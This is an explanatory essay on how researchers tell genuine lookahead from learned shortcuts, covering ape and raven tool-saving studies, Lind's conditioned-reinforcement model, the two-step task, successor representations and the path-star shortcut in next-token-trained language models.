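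Martin-Ordas and Call used a better control, a trap that looked the same and hung in the same place as the real one but had no hole leading into it. Of eight apes that had already succeeded with a trap tube, four responded to whether the trap worked. The required movement also matters. According to Bastos and Taylor, apes learned much faster once they could pull the food toward them instead of pushing it away, and they then passed the inverted-tube control.

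### The path-star task

Language models can pick up a similar cue during training. A model produces text one token at a time, and developers usually train it to predict each token of a correct text from the tokens before it. This method, known as teacher forcing, supplies the correct earlier steps of every answer. When the model answers by itself, it has only the steps it has produced. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small planning task to show how this training can fail, and named the shortcut of relying on the supplied steps the Clever Hans cheat.

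The task uses a graph, which is a set of numbered nodes joined by edges. Several arms lead out from a start node, and the goal is the last node on one of them. Suppose there are three arms:

5 → 12 → 31 → 8

5 → 40 → 7 → 22

5 → 19 → 3 → 60

The model receives the nine edges in a random order, along with the start (5) and the goal (22). It has to output the path 5, 40, 7, 22.

During training, the model is given 5 and 40 before it has to predict 7. It can find the one edge that starts at 40 and read off the other end, without using the goal. The same lookup gives 22 after 7. But three edges start at 5, so a lookup can't determine the first step. To get that step right, the model has to trace the path back from 22 to 7 and from 7 to 40 before it outputs 40.

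A model that has learned only the lookup has to guess the first node. With d arms, it is right 1/d of the time. It then follows whichever arm it picked to the end, so its chance of getting the whole path right is also 1/d. If researchers instead score each node separately, with the correct earlier nodes supplied, the average over an arm of m nodes is (1/d + m − 1) ÷ m, which can look impressive. For a perfect lookup and arms of four nodes, the scores are:

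| Number of arms | First node | Each later node | Average over the four nodes | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 77.5% | 10% |

Longer arms make the average even more misleading. With five arms of ten nodes each, the average rises to 92%, but the model still finds the goal only 20% of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's models behaved much like this. The researchers trained several, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs until the models reproduced every training answer. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right path about 1/d of the time. To check that the lookup was responsible, the researchers supplied a random first node, which was often on the wrong arm. In almost every setting, the models followed that arm to its end nearly 100%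 of the time.

In the path-star task, the model makes its mistake at the first step, and the rest of the sequence follows correctly from it. This differs from the gradual accumulation of errors that critics of language models often mention. In that case, a model that gets 1% of tokens wrong has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens.

The models never learned the first step, even though training penalized them for getting it wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the shortcut removes most of the useful feedback. If a model had to work out every node from the goal, each node in the answer would help it learn one stage of the backward trace. Once it can look up the later nodes, only the first node requires the trace, and the model gets that node right only when every stage is correct. With 10 possible operations at each of five stages, it would have to find one combination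 out of 100,000, with no feedback for partly correct ones.

Two changes to the training support this explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan first replaced the supplied nodes with a meaningless placeholder, making the lookup impossible. Most of the models then couldn't learn even the training graphs, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the whole task, including the first node, and they learned the nodes nearest the goal earliest. In the second change, the models had to output the path in reverse. Only one edge leads into each node on the way back from the goal, so every step is a lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. Success on the reversed task shows that the models could learn to follow edges backward, but it isn't evidence of lookahead.

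*The Factorization Curse* (2024) later studied the same problem, comparing training methods on graphs with two arms, where the shortcut gives 50% accuracy. It argued for training models to predict both forward and backward along a sequence. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) described the role of teacher forcing as a hypothesis and noted that the placeholder method did not work consistently. That inconsistency makes it hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the supplied nodes and how much from the difficulty of learning several steps at once.

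The path-star experiments are also narrow, because they involve small models that were trained on a single task and had to answer immediately. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that choosing the first node requires implicitly working out the path in reverse, and that their training data did not provide this reasoning before the answer. A model that writes out the path from the goal before answering can do the whole task by lookup. The results therefore identify a weakness in one way of training models, but don't show that language models in general can't plan.

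### Removing the cues

Using a tester who doesn't know the answer prevents cues from people only if nobody else nearby knows it either. When Pfungst tested whether the horse Hans knew which weekdays various dates fell on, Hans got 4 of 14 right even though the questioner didn't know the answers. The horse's keeper was present and knew the weekdays for those four dates. Hans failed on more distant dates, which the keeper couldn't work out.

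Using a blind tester does not remove cues in the apparatus. The capuchin that used the distance rule would have scored 95% with any tester, and an ape that likes a tool because of past rewards will pick it whoever runs the test.

Hiding the results of each action, as the plywood did for the crows, tests whether a subject depends on seeing its progress. Some experimenters hide whole stages of a task. For example, in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows problems in which the birds couldn't see one stage from another. This prevents a subject from reacting to the next object as it comes into view, but it is less effective at ruling out habit, because an animal that has practiced a series of movements often enough may be able to complete it without seeing anything.

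In a task with many steps, researchers can also score the first branching choice separately. This is the first point where several actions are available and nothing in view favors the right one. For the crows, it was the choice between the broken and unbroken strings. A subject that reliably chooses correctly here can't be relying on feedback from later steps or on supplied correct steps. It may still have learned the choice from earlier trials or memorized it. The path-star models, for example, chose the correct first node on every graph in their training data.

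## Objects that become valuable through past reward

Before an ape or a raven can take a spoon test, it has to learn what the tool does. Experimenters usually teach this by letting the animal use the correct tool several times to get food. By the time the test begins, the animal has gotten food with that tool but not with the other objects on offer, so it may pick the tool because it has come to like it, without thinking about the problem ahead.

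In what psychologists call conditioned reinforcement, a neutral stimulus becomes rewarding because it has preceded reward. Rustling banana wrappers may have become rewarding in this way for the chimpanzees that Heyes discussed. An ape could likewise come to value a plastic pipe enough to carry it into another room and keep it overnight.

### Apes with pipes and hooks

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave a spoon test to bonobos and orangutans. Scientific American reports that they first trained five apes of each species to get grapes from a container with a thin plastic pipe that fitted the container's slot. In the test, a Plexiglas panel blocked the container, and the pipe lay in the room with three objects that did not fit the slot (a dowel, a dish and a bowl). The ape could take something with it when it left for a waiting room. The experimenters then removed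 the panel and any objects left behind. The ape returned an hour later and could get the grapes if it had brought the pipe.

Six apes had 16 trials each. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, they succeeded 7 times on average, though one ape succeeded 15 times and another only twice. An ape that took one of the four objects at random would succeed about 4 times. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then had to wait 14 hours overnight between collecting the pipe and using it, and they brought it back about half the time. In a third experiment, the apes needed a hook instead of a pipe and could succeed without seeing the apparatus while they chose.

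The psychologist Daniel Povinelli wasn't persuaded, telling Science News that the apes had practiced with the pipe and knew nothing about the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare". Most of the apes didn't bring the pipe back consistently until about halfway through the experiment, as Povinelli would expect if they were gradually learning to associate it with grapes. Mulcahy was most impressed by an orangutan that brought back the wrong object and then reshaped it into a working tool. This suggests that the orangutan knew what would fit the slot, but it was solving a problem in front of it, after failing to bring the right tool an hour earlier.

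Mulcahy and Call tried to rule out simple conditioning with a fourth experiment, in which an ape that brought the hook back was rewarded without having to use it. If apes carry tools only because carrying them has been rewarded, they should have brought this hook back too. Two of the four apes never did, and the other two seldom did. This is the best evidence in the study against a learned attraction, but it isn't conclusive. Lind points out in *What can associative learning do for planning?* that the connection was hard to learn, because the reward came long after the ape picked up the hook and the hook had no use at that point. The apes in this experiment were also new to the tests and had only their initial training to draw on.

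### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reports similar tests on five hand-raised ravens. Earlier studies of planning in the crow family had looked at food hiding, which could be a specialized instinct. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so instinct is less likely to explain success at either.

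Four ravens took part in each of two conditions. In the tool condition, they learned to get food from an apparatus by putting a stone into it, and they could discover that three other objects didn't work. In the token condition, they traded a bottle cap to a person for food 35 times. Each test began in a different place, where an experimenter offered a tray holding the stone or bottle cap and three useless objects, called distractors. After a delay, the apparatus or the trading partner appeared and the raven could use what it had saved.

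In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a piece of food that was smaller and less attractive than the food the raven could earn. When the tray held this food but no tool or token, the ravens always took the food. The table lists the experiments in the order they took place.

| Delay before the item was useful | Small reward on the tray | Chose the tool | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
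| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

In the first experiment, the ravens handed over only 77.6% of the tokens they had chosen. Their self-control also varied considerably. With the small reward on the tray and a 15-minute delay, individual birds chose the useful item on 7 to 12 of 14 trials.

Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan about as well as great apes. Their evidence includes the ravens' behavior on their first trials, before the tests could have taught them anything, and the rise in success rate from about 73% to 100% when the researchers removed the delay.

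The 17-hour delay is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Animals remember for a very long time which objects have brought them food, so a raven that likes bottle caps one evening will still like them the next morning. As Lind remarks, a raven that has learned to trade tokens doesn't forget how by the next day.

### How a tool gains value before the test

Lind worked out how conditioned reinforcement could produce these results, using a model much like those in reinforcement learning. In this model, an animal encounters a stimulus S, performs a behavior B, and encounters a new stimulus S′. For the ravens' tool task, the full sequence is:

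tool → take tool → apparatus → use tool → food

The model stores two kinds of value. The first, v(S→B), is the estimated value of performing behavior B toward stimulus S, such as taking the tool. The second, w(S), is the value that the stimulus itself has acquired through conditioned reinforcement. There is also a fixed inborn value, u, which is high for food and zero for a stone. After each step from S to S′, the model updates both stored values:

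Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here Δ means "the change in", and α is the learning rate, which was one half in the earlier junction example. As in that example, value spreads backward from the reward, so taking the tool can become valuable without leading directly to food.

To choose among the available behaviors, the model uses a formula called the softmax rule:

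P(S→B) = exp[β × v(S→B)] ÷ Σ exp[β × v(S→B′)]

The sum runs over every behavior B′ that the animal could perform. The number β controls how closely choices follow the stored values. If β is zero, the animal chooses at random, and if β is large, it almost always chooses the behavior with the highest value.

Lind set α to 0.2 and β to 1, started every v at 1, and gave the better food a value of 6. Suppose that each w starts at 0, that performing a behavior subtracts no value, and that a raven completes the whole sequence on every trial. The first time the raven takes the stone, the apparatus has no value yet, so v for taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8. The raven then uses the stone and gets food, which raises the apparatus's w from 0 to 1.2. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to an apparatus worth 1.2, so v rises to 0.88. After 5 trials v is about 1.9, and after 15 it is about 5.

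The distractors lose value in the meantime. Each time the raven tries one and gets nothing, v for taking it drops by a fifth. Lind assumed five such experiences, which take v from 1 to about 0.33.

The raven now faces its first test, with v = 5 for the tool and 0.33 for each of three distractors. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(0.33) is about 1.39, the probability that it takes the tool is:

148.4 ÷ (148.4 + 3 × 1.39) ≈ 97%

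If the tray also holds a small reward worth 2, that adds exp(2), or about 7.4, to the bottom of the fraction, and the probability falls to about 93%. So this raven will usually take a stone and leave the food, although nothing in the model represents the future. A planner that passes 90% of the time would do slightly worse, so a pass would give no reason to prefer lookahead as the explanation.

The amount of training makes a large difference, as the same simplified calculation shows:

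| Rewarded training trials | v for taking the tool | Chosen over three untried distractors | Chosen over three distractors after five unrewarded tries each | The same, with a small reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 45% | 62% | 37% |
| 8 | 3.1 | 74% | 85% | 67% |
| 15 | 5.0 | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| 35 | 6.0 | 98% | 99% | 97% |

The ravens had at least 8 training trials with the stone and 35 with the token. After 35 rewarded trades, the token is worth almost as much as the food, and a small reward is rarely chosen over it, even in plain view. Unrewarded experience with the distractors raises the choice of the tool from 74% to 85% after 8 training trials, but has almost no effect after 35.

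Experimenters can't easily solve this by leaving out the training, because an animal that plans also has to know what the stone does and that the other objects don't work. But the same training gives an animal that doesn't plan a strong preference for the stone.

### Why the second value is needed

To test whether ordinary reward learning, in which an animal repeats whatever has just brought it food, would be enough, Lind removed w from the model. This left only the update for v, which is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic formula for how associations grow and weaken.

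The simpler model fails because taking the tool never produces food immediately. The raven next encounters the apparatus, which has an inborn value of zero. Without w, the update therefore pulls v for taking the tool toward zero each time, just as it does for a distractor. After five trials, taking the tool is worth 0.33, and the raven has no reason to prefer it to anything else on the tray. The raven does learn to use the tool at the apparatus, since that brings food immediately, but this doesn't help it choose the tool from the tray.

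The simpler model does even worse when the tray also holds a small reward. With the tool and three distractors all valued at 0.33 and the food at 2, it picks the tool about 11% of the time and the food about 57%. In Lind's simulations, the model without w chose the small reward increasingly often as the trials went on. The real ravens chose the tool or token in nearly three-quarters of such trials.

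Ruling out the simplest kind of conditioning does not rule out the other kinds, and Lind thinks many researchers who study animals overlook this. A fair test of the conditioning explanation has to allow that the animal can learn both what to do and how valuable stimuli are.

### What the simulations matched

Lind put 500 simulated subjects through the ape and raven experiments, using the same learning settings throughout and about as many trials as the real animals had. The simulated apes improved during the two experiments with the pipe and did worse when the tool changed to a hook, as the real apes had. The simulated ravens did well in the first experiment, less well when a small reward appeared on the tray, and almost perfectly in the last experiment. As in the real experiments, the ravens did better overall than the apes.

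Kabadayi and Osvath report that their ravens outperformed orangutans, bonobos and especially chimpanzees at saving tokens, but differences in training may explain the gap. In the studies that Lind simulated, the ravens had more training than the apes, at least with the token, and the apes had no chance before testing to learn that the distractors were useless. Such differences could produce a similar gap between two groups of the same species.

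Some results fit the model less well. The simulated ravens chose the tool less often than the real ones. Lind suggests that the real ravens had an advantage because they had been raised by people and were used to handling many kinds of objects, while the simulated ravens started with no experience. The token results fit closely, except that the small reward tempted the real birds more. The worst fit was the apes' fourth experiment, in which the real apes brought back the hook on only about 2 of 16 trials and the simulated apes did so more often. A larger penalty for carrying the hook would narrow the gap, but having to change a setting to fit this result makes the model a less convincing explanation of it.

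Several other settings were guesses, including the number of unrewarded tries with the distractors. The values of 6 and 2 were also guesses, because Kabadayi and Osvath had not measured how much the ravens preferred the better food. The trends are better evidence than the exact percentages, but they show only that conditioned reinforcement could have produced the behavior. A planner would probably also choose a tool less often when there was food on the tray.

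Lind concludes, with appropriate modesty, that one can't rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of both studies. The paper's comparison with AI is less careful, because it cites programs that beat people at Go and chess as proof of how much associative learning can do. Those programs combine learned values with a search through possible moves, so they are poor evidence for what stored values can achieve alone. Programs that learned to play video games from reward are a better comparison.

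The paper is more persuasive about self-control. Bluegill sunfish, shore crabs and great tits all learn to ignore poor prey when better prey is common, so an animal that passes up a small reward for a later, larger one may not be showing foresight. Lind argues that a raven that leaves a piece of food on the tray could be doing much the same thing as these animals, because the stone or bottle cap has become more valuable to it than the food.

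### The dispute over the delay

Kabadayi and Osvath considered whether the ravens simply liked the tool and the token. They argued that an item with only intrinsic value should be equally attractive however long the ravens had to wait to use it. The ravens chose the items more often when they could use them at once, so Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that the birds must have been taking the future into account. In *Planning and inhibition in corvids* (2017), Kabadayi adds that an animal that finds a tool more rewarding than the food beside it should always take the tool.

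Kabadayi's additional argument fails if choice is at all variable. Under the softmax rule, an animal that values the tool at 5 and the food at 2 doesn't take the tool every time. The argument from the delay is better, but it works only if the item's value stays fixed, and in Lind's model the value changes.

Lind points out that removing the delay also changed how often the ravens' choices led to food. In the earlier experiments, a raven got nothing when it took the item from the tray. It could pick the item up again and use it only after the delay, so at best every second choice of the item led to food. In the last experiment, every choice could lead to food right away.

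The same simplified figures can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. If taking the item leads alternately to nothing and to an apparatus worth 6, the item's value ends up moving between about 2.7 and 3.3. At 3.3, with three distractors and a small reward on the tray, the simulated raven takes the item about 70% of the time. If taking the item always leads straight to the apparatus, its value climbs toward 6 and the simulated raven takes it about 97% of the time. The real ravens went from about 73% to 100%. The match is this close partly by luck, since it depends on guessed reward values, but the calculation shows that a learner with no sense of time can respond to a delay.

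Lind's answer also has a weakness. A higher rate of reward can only raise the item's value gradually, so the ravens should have sometimes taken the small reward at the start of the last experiment. But they chose the tool or token all 98 times across both conditions.

Such a sudden change has another possible explanation. In the last experiment, the ravens walked past the apparatus or the trading partner on their way to the tray. A planner could infer from this that the better food was close by, but the sight of the apparatus could also prompt a raven to take the item that goes with it, as other cues prompt a response. The last experiment also came after all the others, when the ravens had earned the most rewards. These differences make the comparison weak evidence for either side.

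Before Lind ran the simulations, Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf had questioned whether the ravens' success required planning, and Lind presents the simulations as support for their view. Taylor had told Gizmodo that more evidence was needed to rule out "simple attraction to the highly rewarding tool". Auersperg, who also studies animal cognition, disagreed in the same article, saying that the ravens seemed to factor the cost of waiting into their decisions. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) stated that the raven report "does not demonstrate planning in ravens" and called for experiments that explicitly test the alternatives.

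Osvath and Kabadayi's reply, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018), defended their conclusion that ravens plan. It defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no inborn predisposition. Lind responded that the learning model meets this definition. The model picks a stone now, gets food later, and has no instinct for stones or bottle caps. But it can't imagine an outcome or compare two possible futures. If the definition covers the model, a raven could also meet it without any lookahead, and the disagreement is partly about what "planning" means.

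### Rewarded tokens that chimpanzees left behind

An earlier experiment by Dufour and Sterck suggests that past reward alone is not enough to make animals save objects. They thoroughly trained chimpanzees to exchange an object for food, and the chimpanzees did so when the exchange was immediate. But when there was a delay between collecting the object and exchanging it, the chimpanzees failed to collect it. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, argue that an animal drawn to whatever had brought it the most reward should have picked up the object anyway.

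This is a fair objection to the idea that a rewarded object is attractive everywhere. A more careful version of the lean explanation could be that the object was valuable only when a person was asking for it, and nobody was present when the chimpanzees chose. But the failure is just as hard to explain on the rich account, since the same chimpanzees had saved a tool for later use. An animal that can plan an hour ahead for a tool task should be able to do the same for a trade.

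Osvath and Persson then repeated the experiment with two chimpanzees and two orangutans. The token was a strip of metal, and they checked beforehand that none of the apes had a preference for it. After 5 to 14 training trials, all four apes reliably exchanged it for a piece of banana, and they found that both species could also do so after a delay. The check rules out a preference that existed before training, but training could still have created one.

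### Chains of separately learned actions

Conditioned reinforcement can also link actions that an animal has never performed together. If one action produces the stimulus that prompts another, and that stimulus has become rewarding, the animal can perform them in order. Psychologists call this chaining. The most famous example is an experiment with pigeons by Robert Epstein and colleagues.

It was modeled on the work of the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, whose chimpanzees had stacked boxes to reach a banana hanging from the ceiling. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues, 2009) describes how Epstein's group trained pigeons on the parts of a similar problem in separate sessions. In one, a pigeon learned to climb onto a box fixed beneath a small model banana and peck the banana. In the other, with no banana present, the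 pigeon learned to push a box to a green spot on the floor.

For the test, the experimenters placed the box away from the banana and removed the green spot. The pigeons pushed the box under the banana, climbed onto it and pecked, which they had never done before. Pigeons that had learned only to push, or only to climb, never solved the problem. Someone who saw only the test, though, might well have concluded that the successful pigeons had worked out the solution in advance.

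Chaining explains why the pigeons needed both parts of the training. The sight of a box beneath the banana had come before food, so that sight could reward the pushing that produced it. It is less clear why they pushed the box toward the banana when there was no green spot to aim for. They may have treated the banana as a substitute for the spot, or found the box more attractive as it got closer to its familiar position. In either case, a new and effective sequence of actions isn't enough to show lookahead if the animal has already learned the separate actions.

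Wimpenny and colleagues looked for chaining in New Caledonian crows. Food lay deep in a clear tube, and the crow's only tool was too short to reach it. Longer tools lay in other tubes, where the crow couldn't reach them with its beak. In the hardest version, the crow had to use the short tool to get a medium one, the medium one to get a long one, and the long one to get the food.

Three crows had previously pulled tools out of tubes with their beaks and used them to get food. All three used one tool to fetch another on their first trials of the test. Three others without practice at pulling tools out of tubes used one tool to extract another on only 4 of their first 20 trials. Experience with parts of the task helped a great deal, but it was not essential over the whole study, so chaining practiced actions can't account for all of the crows' success. Wimpenny and colleagues also ruled out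 random probing, but they found no firm evidence of humanlike planning.

Their design tested whether the crows were just collecting objects they liked by offering several tools of different lengths and, on some trials, leaving no food in the tube. A crow that values tools for their own sake should pull them out regardless of their length, even when there is no food to reach. A planner should choose a tool long enough to reach the food and leave the tools alone when the tube is empty. The same reasoning applies to a spoon test in which every tool on offer has earned food before, because a general liking for rewarded tools would not help the animal choose among them.

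## Habits and stored predictions that imitate a model of the task

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal performs an action for the sake of its result by making that result less desirable. A rat that presses a lever because it expects a food pellet should press less once it dislikes the pellets. If it presses only because pressing was rewarded before, it should keep pressing, because the lever's stored value hasn't changed. Psychologists have long treated this test as the best way to distinguish these two reasons for pressing.

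### Spoiling the outcome

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavor and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then makes one flavor unpleasant, for example by pairing it with illness in a different place. Finally, the rat gets access to both levers again, but neither delivers pellets.

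The pellets must be withheld because, if pressing still produced the spoiled flavor, a rat with no model could learn to avoid that lever within a few presses. The second lever is needed because illness might put a rat off food in general, and any rat presses less when pellets stop coming. Both effects should reduce pressing on the two levers about equally, so a rat that avoids only the lever for the spoiled flavor must have connected each lever with its own outcome. This shows that the rat can predict one step ahead, which is much less than most planning tests are meant to detect.

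In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams reported that moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after he had made their food unappealing to them, but overtrained rats, which had earned many more pellets, kept pressing. The common interpretation is that control passes from a model to cached values as an action becomes routine. Researchers have had trouble finding the same effect in people, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits through overtraining. So a long training history is a reason to suspect habit, but it doesn't establish that the subject has stopped considering outcomes.

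Devaluation tests also provide very little data. Once a rat has pressed the levers for a while without reward, it has learned that pressing earns nothing, so the experimenter can't easily repeat the test. This is a major reason researchers turned to the two-step task, in which every trial gives some information about how the subject is choosing.

### The two-step pattern

In the two-step task, a person first chooses between options A and B. 70% of the time, A leads to state a and B leads to state b. Researchers call these transitions common and the others rare. They measure how often the person repeats the first choice after a common or rare transition, with and without a reward.

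After a common transition, a planner tends to repeat its choice if it won and switch if it lost. After a rare transition, it tends to do the opposite, because the outcome is evidence about the state that the other option usually leads to. Researchers have taken this interaction between reward and transition as the mark of planning. A simple model-free learner responds only to the reward, so it tends to repeat its choice after a win whether the transition was common or rare. Kool and colleagues note that people show a mixture of the two patterns.

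Planning barely increases reward on the original task, so Akam and two coauthors simulated a version that would give animals more reason to plan. They made the common transitions 80% likely and removed the second choice. One second-stage state was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. A planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for a simple model-free learner. But the changes also made it much easier to produce the planner's pattern of choices without planning.

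### Producing the pattern without planning

The simple model-free learner showed the interaction in the new version, even though it ignored transitions. The interaction came from a difference between the trials that researchers were comparing.

Suppose state a is currently the good one, so A is the correct choice. If the learner chooses A, the trial has a 64% chance of being common and rewarded (0.8 × 0.8), a 16% chance of being common and unrewarded, a 4% chance of being rare and rewarded, and a 16% chance of being rare and unrewarded. If it chooses B, the chances are 16%, 64%, 16% and 4%, in the same order. Now suppose the learner chooses correctly 75% of the time. It will have chosen correctly on about 92% of common, rewarded trials, because 48% of all trials are common, rewarded and correct (0.75 × 64%), while only 4% are common, rewarded and incorrect (0.25 × 16%). The figure is also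 about 92% for rare, unrewarded trials, but about 43% for the other two kinds.

A learner that chooses correctly usually does so because it already strongly prefers that option, and one trial won't reverse that preference. So it tends to repeat its choice after the first two kinds of trial and to switch more often after the others. This matches the planner's pattern, even though the preference existed before the transition took place. Akam and colleagues found that the effect was very small in the original task. They removed it from their own version by including whether the choice had been correct as a factor in the statistical analysis. The interaction then disappeared for the model-free learner but only shrank by about a third for the planner.

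The correction doesn't help with a learner that treats the last trial as a cue. This learner stores separate values for A and B for each of the four ways the last trial can end. Over many swaps of the good and bad states, it settles on a fixed rule. The table shows what the rule does after a trial on which the learner chose A.

| How the trial ended | What the rule picks next | Result |
|---|---|---|
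| State a (common), reward | A | Repeats |
| State b (rare), reward | B | Switches |
| State a (common), no reward | B | Switches |
| State b (rare), no reward | A | Repeats |

The last column matches what a planner tends to do. The rule works because a win in a state suggests that the state is currently the good one, which in this version is true about 80% of the time. The learner never has to predict where A leads. Once it has the rule, it doesn't need to change its stored values when the good and bad states swap. In the simulations, it earned more than the ordinary model-free learners.

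Researchers can distinguish this learner from a planner by testing whether trials before the most recent one affect its choices. A planner's choices depend on the last several trials, with older ones counting for less, whereas this learner uses only the most recent trial.

A more sophisticated strategy also passes that check. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that keeps a running estimate of which state is the good one and has a fixed response of choosing A if it is a and B if it is b. If the agent starts from even odds, one win in a raises the probability that a is good to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. A loss in a then lowers it to 80%, if we ignore the small chance that the states have just swapped. So the agent sticks with A after an isolated loss, as a planner with the same experience might. It earned about as much as the planner, and earlier trials had the same gradually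 fading influence on its choices.

Akam and colleagues could still distinguish this agent from the planner by fitting both models to the choices and comparing the fits. But they had 10 sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, whereas a person usually does about 200. Real subjects may also mix strategies or use one that nobody has modeled.

The agent does have some knowledge, since it keeps track of which state is yielding rewards. Akam and colleagues compare it to a commuter who has learned which route is best at rush hour and which is best at other times. The commuter has to recognize rush hour but doesn't have to think through the journey.

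Strategies like these probably don't explain most human results. Participants usually hear how the task works before they begin, and 200 trials give them little chance to discover the rule. The worry is greater for laboratory animals, which often train for thousands of trials. It may also apply to people who practice much longer than usual, whose planner-like choices hold up even when they do a second demanding task at the same time. They may have become faster at planning or replaced it with a fixed response.

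Artificial neural networks can also learn to produce the pattern. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues used a model-free learning method to train a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. They then fixed its connections and gave it the two-step task, and it produced the planner's pattern. The network could have learned a fixed response to recent rewards, as in the simulations, or something closer to a model of the task.

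### Reversing the transitions

The fixed rules all depend on A usually leading to a. If the experimenter reverses the transitions, so that A now usually leads to b, a win in a becomes a reason to choose B. A subject that still follows the old rule will be wrong about as often as it used to be right. A planner also has to learn about the reversal, but it can then combine the new transitions with what it already knows about the rewards.

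Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, used this control in a task for mice. A mouse first poked its nose into a top or bottom port, and then either a left or a right port lit up and might give it water. The experimenters occasionally reversed which first poke usually led to which side. The 17 mice completed about 230,000 trials after their initial training. Mice behaved very differently in a version without these reversals, which suggests that the version affected their strategy.

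The mice were more likely to repeat a first poke if it had won them water, and also if a common transition had followed it, but they did not show the classic interaction between reward and transition on the trial immediately after a reward. A planner that is still learning the transitions should also be more likely to repeat a poke after a common transition, because arriving at the side it was aiming for supports its belief about where that poke leads. The model that best fitted the mice's choices combined planning with model-free learning, though it also needed several extra features, such as forgetting and a tendency to repeat recent choices.

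Recordings from the mice's brains give some independent evidence that the mice were planning. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicted which side a poke would lead to. Interfering with this region affected how the mice used the transitions they had seen, but not the basic effect of reward.

Even with reversals, a subject could in principle use a fixed strategy by learning a separate response for each combination of transitions and rewards. It would have to infer the current combination from where each poke had led and which sides had been rewarded. This strategy is much harder to learn than "win in a, choose A".

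In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) explain how the two-step task can also make planning look like habit. Suppose a person chooses a whole sequence in advance, such as left and then left again, and carries it out regardless of the state in between. If the sequence is rewarded, the person will probably repeat it, whether the transition was common or rare. This looks model-free, even if the person chose the sequence by comparing the likely results of several. When Morris and Cushman changed the rewards so that planned sequences would no longer produce the model-free pattern, they found evidence that people used both planned sequences and model-free values for single actions.

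### Storing where actions lead

Cached values and a step-by-step model are not the only options. An agent can store a prediction of which states it will visit, and keep this separate from how rewarding each state is. The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced this idea, called the successor representation, in 1993. The value of a state is then:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

The sum runs over every state s′. R(s′) is the reward in that state, and M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent expects to visit it after starting in s. Most versions give later visits less weight, but the example below weights all visits equally.

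The agent can learn M much as it learns cached values, by making a small correction after every step. When it moves from s to s′, it adjusts its predictions for s toward one visit to s plus all the visits it already predicts from s′. When choosing, it only has to multiply and add. M takes more storage than cached values do, since a maze with 100 locations requires 100 cached values but 10,000 successor predictions.

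Suppose an agent can start in A1 or B1. Each is the beginning of a chain:

A1 → A2 → A3, which pays 10

B1 → B2 → B3, which pays 1

After enough experience, the agent's stored predictions for A1 are one visit each to A1, A2 and A3. Of these, only A3 has a reward, so the value of A1 is 1 × 10 = 10. The same calculation gives B1 a value of 1. An agent with plain cached values has the same two numbers, 10 and 1. Both agents start in A1.

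The experimenter then swaps the rewards, so that A3 gives 1 and B3 gives 10, and starts each agent several times in A2 and B2 so that it can learn this. Neither agent visits A1 or B1 during this stage. The agent with successor predictions updates R for the two final states. At its next choice, it computes 1 × 1 = 1 for A1 and 1 × 10 = 10 for B1, and correctly chooses B1 without tracing either chain. The agent with cached values has learned new values for the later states but still has 10 and 1 stored for A1 and B1, so it still chooses A1.

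Suppose instead that the experimenter keeps the rewards the same and changes the second steps, so that A2 leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3. The agents again learn about the change by starting in A2 and B2. The correct choice is now B1, because it leads through B2 to the reward of 10 in A3. But the agent hasn't been through A1 since the change, so its successor predictions for A1 still include a visit to A3. It calculates 10 for A1 and 1 for B1, and wrongly chooses A1.

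| Chooser | After training | After the rewards swap | After the second steps change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | A1 | A1 | A1 |
| Stored successor predictions | A1 | B1 | A1 |
| Step-by-step model | A1 | B1 | B1 |

Researchers can change the rewards in a task, which is called reward revaluation, or change which states lead to which, which is called transition revaluation. An agent that adapts only to reward revaluation may be unable to work through a sequence of steps.

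Outcome devaluation is a reward revaluation, because the lever still produces the same pellets and only their value has changed. A rat with stored successor predictions would therefore pass the test. The original two-step task also can't distinguish stored predictions from planning. Its transition probabilities never change, so the stored predictions for A are 70% a and 30% b, the same figures a planner would use, and both agents make identical calculations.

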